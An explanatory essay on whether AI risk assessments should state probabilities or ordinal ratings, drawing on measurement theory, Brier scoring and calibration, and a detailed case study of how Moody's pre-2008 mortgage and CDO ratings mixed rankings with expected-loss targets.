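# When AI risk assessments should report probabilities and when ordinal ratings

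## What a probability states and what a rating states

A risk assessment is a written judgement of what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is. Engineers write them for dams and reactors, banks for loans, and intelligence services for wars. The companies that develop the most capable AI models now write them for those models. These assessments usually express likelihood as either a probability or an ordinal rating. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how likely a defined event is over a defined period. An ordinal rating is a category or score that places one risk above or below another without specifying how far apart they are. People easily confuse the two because a rating can also be written as a number, and someone with only a hunch can still express it as a percentage.

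Suppose a reviewer has examined an AI system and thinks it unlikely that criminals will use it to cause a serious incident. The reviewer could write "low", "2 out of 5" or "0.1% a year". A reader of "low" can do little more than rank the system below one that the same reviewer called "medium", and even that ranking fails if the two ratings come from reviewers who use the labels differently. "2 out of 5" gives the same information in digits unless the reviewer explains how far a 2 lies from a 3. (It might also be an index, a score built by combining several indicators, whose units have no meaning outside the scale.) A reader can calculate with "0.1% a year". A thousand such systems would produce about one incident a year, and one system running for ten years has a chance of just under 1%. If an incident would cost $100 million, a fair insurance premium is about $100,000 a year.

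This arithmetic depends on the reviewer having a reason to write 0.1% rather than 1%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk-management standards accept qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative measures, and that numbers can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Some AI risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical record to start from. If the reviewer wrote 0.1% merely because the previous system got 0.2% and this one seemed safer, the figure is a ranking that looks like a probability. The insurance premium would then have no sound basis, and the insurer couldn't tell that from the number alone.

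### What survives a change of labels

The usual account of how probabilities and ratings differ comes from psychology. From 1932 to 1940, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether human sensation could be measured, and ended about as divided as it began. One of the scales it considered was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that the committee was really disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by how far someone can change the numbers and still have the scale do its job.

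On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and any two can be swapped. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. One can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 in any useful sense. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only the unit can change, and "twice as long" holds in both inches and centimetres. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, a 1996 paper, restates the resulting rule that if two ways of writing the numbers are equally legitimate, people should use only statistics that do not depend on the choice between them.

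A reviewer rates one company's two AI systems 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and another company's two systems 1 and 4. The first company looks riskier because its average is 3 and the second's is 2.5. If the five categories are relabelled 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20, their order is the same and the reviewer has learned nothing new, but the averages become 3 and 5.5, so the second company looks riskier. Sums reverse in the same way (6 against 5 becomes 6 against 11), and so do products (9 against 4 becomes 9 against 10), which is a problem for the many risk matrices that multiply one score by another. Relabelling doesn't change the order or anything that depends only on order. The system originally rated 4 is still the worst of the four, and the median system in a list of 101 is still the median.

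Psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, and Stevens did not want to outlaw the practice, granting that it often "leads to fruitful results". He pointed out that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. That error may be tolerable for an intelligence test with roughly even steps. It is much more worrying for risk ratings, where the step from 1 to 2 may be a factor of two and the step from 4 to 5 a factor of a thousand, and where usually nobody has checked how large the steps are.

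The probability scale is even more fixed than the scale for length, which can be measured in different units. Impossibility is always 0 and certainty is always 1, so neither the zero nor the unit can change. Readers can therefore meaningfully compare probabilities by their differences or ratios.

### The marks of a probability

A number between 0 and 1 is a probability only if its author has specified what it is the probability of. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) illustrate the ambiguity with a weather forecast in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A 40% chance of rain might mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days, that 40% of the region will get wet, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case rain by evening is nearly certain. AI systems raise the same ambiguity with larger consequences. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of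 causing serious harm in any single conversation, and holds a million independent conversations a day, the chance of at least one serious harm in a year is about 31%. Both figures correctly describe the same product, so a developer who is free to choose the event can choose which figure to report. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking".

Once the author has fixed the event, the period and the population, the probability has to obey certain rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out the standard ones. No probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of an event and its absence therefore add to 1. A reviewer who gives 0.1% to an incident in a given year has given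 99.9% to a year without one, and should be willing to defend that second figure too.

Conditional probabilities, the chance of one event given another, can be multiplied along a chain of events. Say there is a 5% chance this year that a criminal group gets past a system's filters, a 10% chance that a group that gets past them attempts a serious attack, and a 20% chance that such an attempt succeeds. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A reader who doubts the 20% can replace it with 40%, which doubles the result. Ordinal ratings such as "low", "low" and "medium" can't be multiplied in this way.

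Probabilities can also be compared across fields. An annual chance of 0.1% means the same thing whether a hydrologist states it about a flood or a security analyst states it about a cyberattack, so a government dividing one budget between the two risks can compare how likely they are. It can't do this with two ratings of "low", because the hydrologist and the analyst have no common measure for the word.

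The most important use of a probability is to calculate expected loss, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. The sizes must also be in real units, such as dollars or lives. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an extreme harm with a tiny probability can come out as a minimal risk, though people often don't want to treat it as one. They describe an alternative in which a regulator looks at severity first and estimates probability only for the systems that could do grave damage. This alternative still requires probabilities for those systems.

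### Three systems, two worlds

A reviewer might rate three AI systems 1, 2 and 3, from least to most likely to cause an incident within a year. Those ratings could equally reflect probabilities of 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, or probabilities of 10%, 11% and 12%.

Suppose an incident would cost $100 million in either case, and the owner of the three systems can afford only one of two safeguards, each costing $600,000 a year. The first is a strict control on system C that eliminates its risk, and the second is a lighter control on all three systems that halves the risk of each.

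| | Widely spaced probabilities | Closely spaced probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss, A (rated 1) | $100 | $10 million |
| Expected yearly loss, B (rated 2) | $10,000 | $11 million |
| Expected yearly loss, C (rated 3) | $1 million | $12 million |
| Loss averted by the strict control on C | $1 million | $12 million |
| Loss averted by the lighter control on all three | $505,050 | $16.5 million |

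If the probabilities are widely spaced, the strict control on C is the right purchase, and the lighter control does not cover its cost. If they are closely spaced, the lighter control is better by $4.5 million a year. An owner who has only the ratings cannot tell which case holds, so the natural reaction of spending the money on the system with the worst rating could be an expensive mistake. Adding up the ratings makes things worse, since 1 + 2 = 3 suggests that A and B together are about as dangerous as C. They are about a hundredth as dangerous under the widely spaced probabilities and nearly twice as dangerous under the closely spaced ones.

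Ratings are enough when a decision depends only on the order of the risks. If the owner can send an auditor to only one system, and the audit would remove the same share of the risk whichever system it covered, the auditor should go to C in both cases. To decide how much to spend, whether a risk is acceptable, or how several risks add up, the owner also needs to know how large the risks are.

### Probabilities from judgement, and how to score them

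The 10% and the 1 in a million above are assumed figures. For a real system without a long record of incidents, the number has to come from somebody's judgement. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, used prices to explain what such a number measures. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a contract that pays a pound of gold if some event happens and nothing if it does not. The contract's value to a person, in pounds of gold, is that person's probability for the event. Somebody who thinks a thousandth of a pound of gold is a fair price, whether buying or selling, gives the event a probability of 0.1%.

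Some combinations of these prices guarantee a loss. Suppose a reviewer thinks 30 cents is fair for a contract that pays $1 if there is an incident this year, and 80 cents is fair for one that pays $1 if there is none. A bettor sells the reviewer both contracts for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the reviewer gets back $1 and loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The theorem behind the approach is that a person is safe from Dutch books exactly when their prices are "coherent", meaning that they obey the rules of probability.

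Betting is an imperfect way to measure a person's probabilities. People may refuse to bet, or name a lower price for buying a bet than for selling it, which suggests that their probability is a range rather than a point. The theory of belief and plausibility is one formal way to record that range. People may also bluff. And some events would prevent the winner from collecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds. Anyone who uses bets to estimate the probability of a catastrophe faces the same problem. De Finetti himself came to worry that a bookmaker's presence encourages people to announce probabilities they do not hold, as Berkovitz recounts in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. He moved to a scoring method without a bookmaker.

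That method was a variant of one from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop weather forecasters from playing the system, that is, from issuing whatever forecast would look best under the office's marking scheme instead of what they believed. The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's original also added the squared gap for "no rain", which doubles the figure, so it ran from 0 to 2. Most people now count the event only once, and the score runs from 0 to 1.)

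If a forecaster gives rain a 90%, 70%, 20% and 10% chance on four days and it rains only on the first, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which average about 0.14. A colleague who knew only that it rains on one day in four and forecast 25% every day would score about 0.19, so the forecaster did better despite the bad miss on the second day. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten days, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, where forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

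Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* but writes *f*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *f* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from writing 30%, 0.25 from writing 50%, and 0.30 from writing 0%.

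The same score also penalises incoherence, without needing a bettor to exploit it. On Brier's original version, the reviewer who gave 30% to an incident and 80% to its absence will score 1.13 if there is an incident and 0.13 if there is not. Changing these to 25% and 75%, which add to one, gives 1.125 or 0.125, which is lower and therefore better in both cases. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended a theorem of de Finetti's to show that, for a whole family of scores, any incoherent set of numbers can be replaced by a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

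### Good order, wrong numbers

A score of this kind combines two skills, and a forecaster can have either one without the other. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases that end in harm above cases that do not, even if the stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies.

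In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 cause an incident during the year. One reviewer gave 2% to each of those 10 and 1% to each of the other 90. This reviewer's discrimination is perfect, since every system that caused an incident was ranked above every system that did not. The calibration is very poor, because the probabilities add up to about one expected incident and there were ten. A second reviewer could not tell the systems apart and gave each one 10%, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing which to inspect. The first reviewer's Brier score is about 0.096 and the second's is 0.090. Lower scores are better, so the reviewer who ranked the systems perfectly gets the worse score.

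Brier's data contain a partial version of this. In a series of 85 rain forecasts by the Weather Bureau, it rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, then 10%, 29% and 40% of the time as the forecasts rose, and 50% of the time when the forecast was 80% or more. Rain became more frequent at every step, so the forecasts were useful for ranking days by their chance of rain. But a reader who took "80% or more" literally would have greatly overestimated that chance. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

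The advice was easy to follow because the Bureau had the outcomes. With a year of results, the reviewer in the example could keep the ranking, replace 1% with something close to 0 and 2% with something close to 100%, and be nearly perfect next time if the pattern held. Without outcomes, nobody knows which correction to make or whether one is necessary, so an assessor can be skilled at ordering risks and still have no way to turn that order into probabilities.

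### When outcomes arrive, and when they do not

How much anyone can check an estimate therefore depends on ground truth, the observed outcome to compare it with. Risk assessments fall into four situations with respect to ground truth, and the methods that work in one mostly do not work in the others.

When outcomes are frequent, calibration can be checked by keeping records of forecasts and results. The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public nationwide since 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), and forecasters learn from seeing within hours or days whether it rained. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), an account of American forecasting programmes, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities using their own judgement. Some parts of AI risk can be checked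 in the same way, for example the rate at which a filter lets through a known type of forbidden request.

Other harms, like airliner crashes or dam failures, are observable but so rare that there is little evidence to go on. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a system's yearly chance of an incident is below 1 in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 system-years without one. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about three million. A single year without an incident is almost no evidence, because such a year has a 99.9% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 99% chance if the risk is 1%. Assessors can pool similar systems and study near misses, but they then have to argue that the systems really are similar. They also need to be careful with zeros. As Gasiola and colleagues observe, an analyst who reads probability strictly as observed frequency may assign 0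 to anything not yet in the data, and a company that stands to gain from a zero then has a reason to collect little data. A Bayesian analyst, who starts from a prior probability and revises it in light of evidence, will always have an estimate above zero, though it depends mostly on the prior while the data are thin.

In a third group of cases, assessors can observe the outcome only after the decision. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone can see what people do with it. The outcome may later help evaluate the assessor, but it comes too late to help with that release, and the next model will be different. The decision also affects the evidence. If the assessor's estimate is high and the developer adds safeguards in response, a year without incidents may mean that the estimate was too high or that the safeguards worked. If the developer cancels the release, nobody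 will learn what would have happened if the model had been released without restrictions.

Some outcomes can never be observed, such as whether a cancelled model would have caused an attack. Human extinction is another, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. If a century passes without extinction, that single result is consistent with both a 1% forecast and a 10% forecast.

Where the outcome comes too late or never, three kinds of check remain.

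An outsider can check whether an assessor's probabilities are coherent. The probabilities for the different outcomes should add to one, the chance of a catastrophe this decade should be at least as large as the chance of one this year, and the same event should get the same number under two descriptions. Failures are common enough to be worth looking for, but passing proves little, because assigning 0.1% and 99.9% to two outcomes is as coherent as assigning 40% and 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherence to logical consistency and remarks that coherence alone lacks "an analogue of truth". The usual reason to be coherent is also weaker for outcomes that nobody can ever observe. Berkovitz points out that bets on such events are never settled, so incoherent prices never lose anyone money, and argues that this is why de Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone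 could verify. *The World According to De Finetti* (2009), the abstract of a Perimeter Institute talk, attributes to him the related view that coherence binds only beliefs that people could verify together, which excludes a pair such as "an incident if we release" and "an incident if we do not".

An outsider can also check the assessor's nearer-term forecasts. If the assessor has a theory on which AI-enabled attacks become likely within ten years, the theory should also imply forecasts for the next twelve months, such as how many smaller attacks will occur, which capabilities they will involve, and how much they will cost the attacker. Someone can score those forecasts once the year is over. However, skill at one-year questions may or may not extend to ten-year ones, and for the events people fear most there is no data on whether it does.

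The third check is whether the components of the estimate can be measured. Nuclear power engineers break an accident into a tree of smaller failures, some of which they can test or count, and Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts to do the same for AI. In the chain of 5%, 10% and 20% above, testers could measure how often skilled attackers get past the filters, and police records might help estimate how many groups attempt attacks. But nobody can measure in this way whether the chain is complete. The product omits attacks by routes the analyst did not think of, and common causes that make several safeguards fail on the same day. Good component estimates narrow the range of defensible totals, but the final figure still contains a judgement that no outcome has tested.

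### Does a probability for a single event mean anything?

Some people deny that "the probability that this model causes a catastrophe" means anything. This is part of an old dispute about what a probability is. In one tradition, a probability is a physical fact about the world, typically how often something happens over a long series of trials. A model is released only once, so its release has no frequency of its own. To assign one, the assessor has to put the model into a class, such as all AI models released so far, all models with this capability, or all models from this company, and these classes give different rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, adds that the right class seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear how to say which evidence is relevant without appealing to probabilities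 again.

Critics also complain that the betting account is too permissive. A person could assign a probability of 99.9% to an absurd claim and break no rule, as long as their other probabilities were coherent with it. The statistician R. A. Fisher dismissed probabilities of this kind as "measuring merely psychological tendencies" and as useless to science.

De Finetti has a good reply to the point about repetition. *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event* sets out his argument that repeatable events are themselves doubtful, because nobody knows all the conditions of a trial well enough to say that a second trial was the same. No two rainy Tuesdays are alike, for example, so a forecaster who treats them as alike is making the kind of judgement that the critics wanted to avoid.

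People also have to act, and their decisions can imply a probability. An owner who cares only about expected loss and pays $600,000 a year to remove a possible $100 million loss is acting as though the yearly probability of that loss were at least 0.6%. If the same owner declines to pay, they are acting as though it were lower. Ramsey thought every decision was a bet in this sense. The choice implies a probability even if the owner doesn't write it down, but an unwritten number is harder for others to criticise.

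This seems enough to show that a single-event probability has a meaning, because stating one commits the assessor to some choices and rules out others. It does not show that anyone else should adopt the number. Berkovitz fairly defends de Finetti from the charge that his view permits arbitrary probabilities by stressing that he expected them to come from rigorous reasoning on all the available information. But a reader can tell whether an assessor has met that standard only by seeing the reasoning or a record of scored forecasts. If two assessors both write "1%" for the same event, they mean the same thing, but a reader has much better reason to act on the figure from an assessor with several hundred scored forecasts than from one with none.

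## Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit ratings are grades for how safe it is to lend to a company, a government or a pool of loans. John Moody published the first ones, for American railroad bonds, in 1909. Outcomes are easier to observe than for most risks because a borrower either pays or doesn't. Between 2000 and 2007, the company he founded, Moody's, rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home mortgages and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from pools of other debt. Many of these securities that had the top grade later failed to pay. The rating agencies had poor models and poor incentives, but there was also confusion about what the ratings meant. Moody's described its letters as a ranking, while its own software and the law treated them as amounts of risk.

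### What a letter meant

Moody's grades run from Aaa through Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa and Ca to C, and the numbers 1 to 3 divide most of them into smaller steps called notches. Its main rivals, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, start at AAA and use slightly different letters. Bonds rated Baa3 or BBB- and above are investment grade, and investors call the rest junk. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, S&P and Fitch based their grades on the probability of default. Moody's used expected loss, so its grades also depended on how much investors would lose in a default.

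A bond with a 10% chance of a default that costs investors a tenth of their money has an expected loss of 1%. So does a bond with a 1% chance of a default that costs them everything. Moody's method would give the two bonds the same grade and S&P's would not, but investors and regulators mostly treated the agencies' letter grades as equivalent.

In its 2004 definitions, Moody's also described its grades in two ways, as "opinions of the relative credit risk" of bonds, which implies a ranking, and as "measures of expected loss". By March 2007 it said it intended a given grade to carry the same expected loss rate over a given period for every kind of borrower on its global scale, including pools of mortgages. These passages appear in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which Moody's acknowledged in 2017 when it settled claims over its pre-crisis ratings.

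To keep grades consistent, Moody's compared the results of its CDO models with a published table of "idealized" expected losses that it had drawn up in 1989. These are some of the ten-year values:

| Grade | Idealized expected loss over ten years | On $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | 0.0055% | $5,500 |
| Aa1 | 0.055% | $55,000 |
| Aa2 | 0.11% | $110,000 |
| A2 | 0.66% | $660,000 |
| Baa2 | 1.98% | $1.98 million |
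| Ba2 | 7.425% | $7.4 million |
| B2 | 14.96% | $15 million |

The size of a notch varies across this table. The step from Aaa to Aa1 multiplies the expected loss by ten, the step from Aa1 to Aa2 doubles it, and the step from B2 to B3 raises it by less than a third.

The numbers were based on little evidence. Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) explains that the company set the ten-year default rates for A2, Baa2, Ba2 and B2 to those it had observed for corporate borrowers between 1970 and 1989. It set the rates for Aaa and Aa2 below the historical ones, interpolated the rest, and multiplied all the rates by an average loss severity. The Aaa figure, the most important in the table, therefore partly reflected the company's decision about how safe Aaa ought to be.

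### Letters as pass marks

Laws and regulations used letter ratings as if each stood for a definite amount of risk. From 1931 American banks could carry a publicly traded bond at its book value only if it was rated BBB or higher. From 1989 pension funds could buy asset-backed securities rated A or higher. A 2001 rule required banks to hold five times as much capital against a BBB mortgage security as against an AAA one, and ten times as much against a BB one, but a ranking can't justify those multiples.

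Private contracts contained similar limits. In a 2004 survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 87% of responding organisations with outstanding debt said they had been required to maintain a particular rating. When the bond insurer MBIA was downgraded in 2008, such clauses made it liable for $2.9 billion in termination payments and $4.5 billion in collateral. Many pension funds and university endowments lacked the staff and loan-level data to do their own analysis, so they relied on ratings instead.

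### Mortgage grades without expected losses

A mortgage-backed security pools home loans and divides the claims on them into tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach each higher tranche only after the one below it is wiped out. A tranche's protection against losses is called its credit enhancement.

A grade that measures expected loss also has to account for the thickness of a tranche. If a pool loses 11% of its value, a tranche that absorbs losses between 10% and 11% loses everything, while one that absorbs losses between 10% and 30% loses only a twentieth of its value. The two are equally likely to default, since both start losing money when the pool's losses pass 10%, but the thinner one has a much larger expected loss relative to its value.

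From 2001, Moody's mortgage tools did not calculate expected loss for any tranche below Aaa. A rating committee supplied the whole pool's expected loss and the enhancement needed for Aaa. The tools then used what the Justice Department document calls a "simple arithmetic algorithm" to produce the enhancement needed for each lower grade. Moody's had designed the tools to reproduce the grades of an older model that did calculate expected losses. Staff added special rules for thin tranches, but these involved no loss calculation either.

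The algorithm also assumed that the enhancement for a B2 grade equalled the pool's expected loss. An internal memo from January 2007 said this was "NOT correct" and advised staff not to describe the two as the same, because the topic was "pretty sensitive". Four months earlier, Moody's had told the public that its new subprime model included a tool that "matches expected losses to Moody's guidelines".

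In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a colleague's first check showed "our ratings are 4 notches off", and called this "the biggest issue TODAY". Committee notes from that month record the possibility that the mortgage grades were closer to probability-of-default ratings. The size of a four-notch error depends on the starting grade. On the ten-year table, a drop from Baa2 to Ba3 multiplies the expected loss by about five, and a drop from Aa2 to A3 multiplies it by nine.

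This was a fairly clear case of a mislabelled scale. The tools copied the pattern of an earlier set of expected-loss grades, and Moody's kept presenting the resulting ratings as measurements of expected loss.

### A softer standard for Aaa

Moody's CDO analysts did calculate expected losses, but they changed the target. In March 2004 an internal memo warned that Moody's "may not be able to compete" under its existing Aaa standard for synthetic CDOs, which take on credit risk through derivatives instead of buying the debt. On 15 April a committee allowed analysts to use the geometric mean of the Aaa and Aa1 targets while a task force reviewed the table. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the new ten-year target was

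√(0.0055% × 0.055%) ≈ 0.0174%.

The expected loss allowed on $100 million of Aaa notes rose from $5,500 to about $17,400, or 3.2 times as much. By 2005, Moody's had extended the practice to CDOs that hold actual debt. In May 2006, the committee let all its structured-finance groups choose among the published target, the geometric mean and the ordinary average. The ordinary average was 0.03025%, 5.5 times the published target.

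The committee's minutes recorded that "[n]o formal announcement" would follow. Moody's built the geometric mean into rating software that it gave to outsiders, who would not readily have noticed it. Many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew about the change, but Moody's published nothing for the wider market. It returned to the original target in November 2008, again without telling investors. When it removed the geometric mean from the software in 2010, it announced only that Aaa results had become about half a notch more conservative.

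"Half a notch" is accurate, since the geometric mean lies halfway between two grades when each step multiplies the expected loss. Half a notch raises the expected loss by 13% between B2 and B3 but more than triples it between Aaa and Aa1, where a reader who assumed notches were roughly equal would have badly underestimated the change.

There was a technical case for the softer target. The published Aaa target was, according to the minutes, "extraordinarily conservative" compared with the historical default rates of corporate bonds, and Moody's had indeed set it below those rates in 1989. But after two years of review the committee voted to keep the published table, and analysts continued to use the softer target. By May 2007, when they rated CDOs built out of other CDOs, they were raising the assumed default probabilities of the Aaa tranches inside because they knew those tranches had met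 only the softer target. Investors who had bought the same tranches were not told to make the same adjustment.

The models and the table were also inconsistent because only the models discounted future losses to their present value. This made good grades easier to achieve when interest rates were high. One analyst estimated that the effect over ten years was at most one notch.

The Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia settled with Moody's for nearly $864 million. The case shows one practical advantage of numerical targets. Without a number in Moody's published Aaa standard, outsiders could not have later proved that the company departed from it.

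### Assumed and actual failures

A threefold change in the target is small compared with the losses that followed. Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted how many of the securities issued in 2006 had missed promised principal payments. Their CDO figures cover CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, mainly mortgage securities.

| Moody's original grade | Mortgage-backed securities that missed principal | CDOs that missed principal |
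|---|---|---|
| Aaa | Just under 10% | Over 80% |
| Baa | Over 80% | Over 90% |

These figures are shares of tranches with any shortfall, so they can't be compared directly with an expected loss. But even if the failed Aaa CDO tranches had lost an average of only 1% of their value, the loss rate across all Aaa CDO tranches would have been about 0.8%, which is 145 times the published ten-year target and 46 times the softer one.

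The comparison is more direct for S&P, whose grades referred to default. *Have Rating Agencies Got off Lightly in the U.S.?*, an analysis by the consultancy Fideres, reports that AAA CDOs of this kind from 2006 had an assumed lifetime default probability of less than 0.01%. It reports that 50% of them defaulted, at least 5,000 times the assumed rate.

Defenders of the agencies pointed to the wider record. IFR's *The road to credibility*, an article in the financial trade press, cited S&P figures showing that only 0.7% of all AAA structured securities had defaulted over 30 years, although 19% had lost their AAA grade. These figures are relevant to whether structured finance as a whole was worthless, but they don't help someone who bought a 2006 CDO, because an average over 30 years and many kinds of asset hides the group that failed. Defaults can also take years to follow a downgrade, so an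 early count understates the eventual default rate.

The table shows that Aaa mortgage tranches failed far less often than Baa mortgage tranches, so the ratings ranked them correctly. Among CDOs, the two grades failed at similar rates. The ranking did not hold across the two products, because an Aaa CDO tranche failed about as often as a Baa mortgage tranche. Even an investor who used the ratings only to judge which of those two was safer, and not to estimate how likely either was to fail, would have been misled.

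Over a longer period, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (2017), also found persistent differences between the performance of corporate and structured securities with the same grade. The severity of downgrades differed too. The commission's staff cite the economists Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, who found that Moody's downgraded structured securities by an average of 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. For corporate bonds, the average rating change was 1.8 notches even during the recession and bankruptcies of 2000 to 2002.

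### More AAA than the model allowed

Part of the gap arose after the models had run. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies, which they did not name. They knew what share of each CDO the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA and what share was actually rated AAA.

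The model's results were in line with those of a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the model's AAA share and the share the agency gave was only 0.49. The agency gave more AAA than its model did in 84% of cases, and the average increase was 12.1 percentage points of the whole CDO. The increases were largest where the model's share was smallest. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model shares, the model's share averaged 42.6% and the agency's averaged 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest model shares, the adjustment was about zero.

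Analysts sometimes have good reasons to overrule a model, such as a CDO having an experienced manager, insurance or other protections. But these factors did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades later. This suggests that the analysts were not adding useful information. It doesn't prove that they were trying to please clients, since honest mistakes could produce the same pattern.

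Griffin and Tang also compared the default probabilities with the agency's own criteria. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed between January 1997 and March 2007 met the agency's AAA standard, and more than nine in ten met only the AA standard. Applying the looser standard added about 2.7 percentage points of AAA, less than departing from the model did. But enlarging an AAA tranche also shrinks the tranches below it, which absorb losses first. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its default standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have averaged BBB and been worth about 20% less.

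### How much information would AAA require?

Even a rating agency that followed its rules perfectly might not have known enough to award a AAA rating. Pollanen (2026) tries to prove this with Bayes' theorem in *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*.

Suppose that 10,000 tranches are candidates for AAA and that half of them will turn out to be sound. The agency wants 99.99% of its AAA tranches to be sound. If it gives the grade to all 5,000 sound tranches, it can afford to let through, on average, only half of one bad tranche. A sound tranche must therefore be about 10,000 times as likely as a bad one to receive the grade. In general, the required ratio is

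*t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*,

where *t* is the reliability that the grade is supposed to have and *b* is the share of sound candidates. Lowering the reliability to 99.9% reduces the requirement to about 1,000. If 99% of the candidates are sound, as Pollanen assumes for companies that seek AAA, even 99.99% reliability requires a ratio of only about 100.

Pollanen estimates what was achievable from published models that predict which borrowers will default. If their scores follow bell curves, models of typical accuracy reach ratios of roughly 50 to 300 at strict cut-offs. Pollanen uses 100 as a benchmark ceiling and concludes that the grade required about 100 times more discrimination than was available, or 10 times more at 99.9% reliability. Dividing the same pool into tranches adds no information about the loans, because it is only a calculation on existing data.

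The theorem is correct, but the conclusion also depends on what counts as failure and on the assumed share of sound candidates. Pollanen counts a downgrade to junk within five years as a failure, but the reliability targets come from the default record of corporate bonds, so a 99.99% target refers to the chance of avoiding default, not the chance of avoiding a downgrade.

The result changes if failure means missed principal instead. By that definition, about 90% of the 2006 Aaa mortgage tranches survived. If the candidates were equally sound, 99.9% reliability would require a ratio of 111, close to Pollanen's benchmark. Only about 20% of the Aaa CDO tranches survived, which implies a ratio of about 4,000. The argument is therefore much stronger for CDOs than for ordinary mortgage securities.

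These survival rates also come from a single housing crash that hit nearly all the tranches together, and nobody could have known them in 2006. A simpler calculation doesn't depend on them. If a national crash would make 80% of Aaa CDO tranches fail, the grade can be 99.9% reliable only if the chance of such a crash during the tranches' lifetime is below 1 in 800. An agency would have needed strong evidence to assume so low a chance, and its data came mostly from good years.

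Pollanen concedes that a thicker cushion changes the event and can make a tranche easier to certify. The result therefore applies to the CDOs that banks actually issued, and a smaller AAA tranche could still have deserved its rating. The extension to today's collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made of corporate loans, is less convincing because Pollanen assumes that only 40% of candidates are sound, although no AAA tranche of a CLO has ever lost principal. Pollanen is right that a clean record from mostly favourable years proves little, but that record doesn't support the 40% assumption.

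### The defence that ratings only rank

Moody's now describes its grades as "opinions of ordinal, horizon-free credit risk" that do not target any default rate. Its reasoning is sensible for corporate bonds. Default rates rise in every recession and fall afterwards, so an agency that tied each grade to a fixed default rate would have to downgrade much of the market and then upgrade it again. An investor choosing between two bonds may prefer a stable ranking.

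This defence fails for CDOs because an agency can't rate a CDO without probabilities. Moody's assigned each security in the pool a default probability based on its letter, simulated how many would default together, and calculated the expected loss of each tranche. It could not have run the simulation knowing only that one bond was safer than another. Moody's acknowledges that some of its models need numbers attached to the letters, and describes the table that supplies them as a fixed benchmark that keeps the models consistent with one another. Such a benchmark can preserve a ranking if its errors are similar everywhere, but in 2006 they were not. Baa mortgage securities were far riskier than the table implied, and CDOs bought them in bulk.

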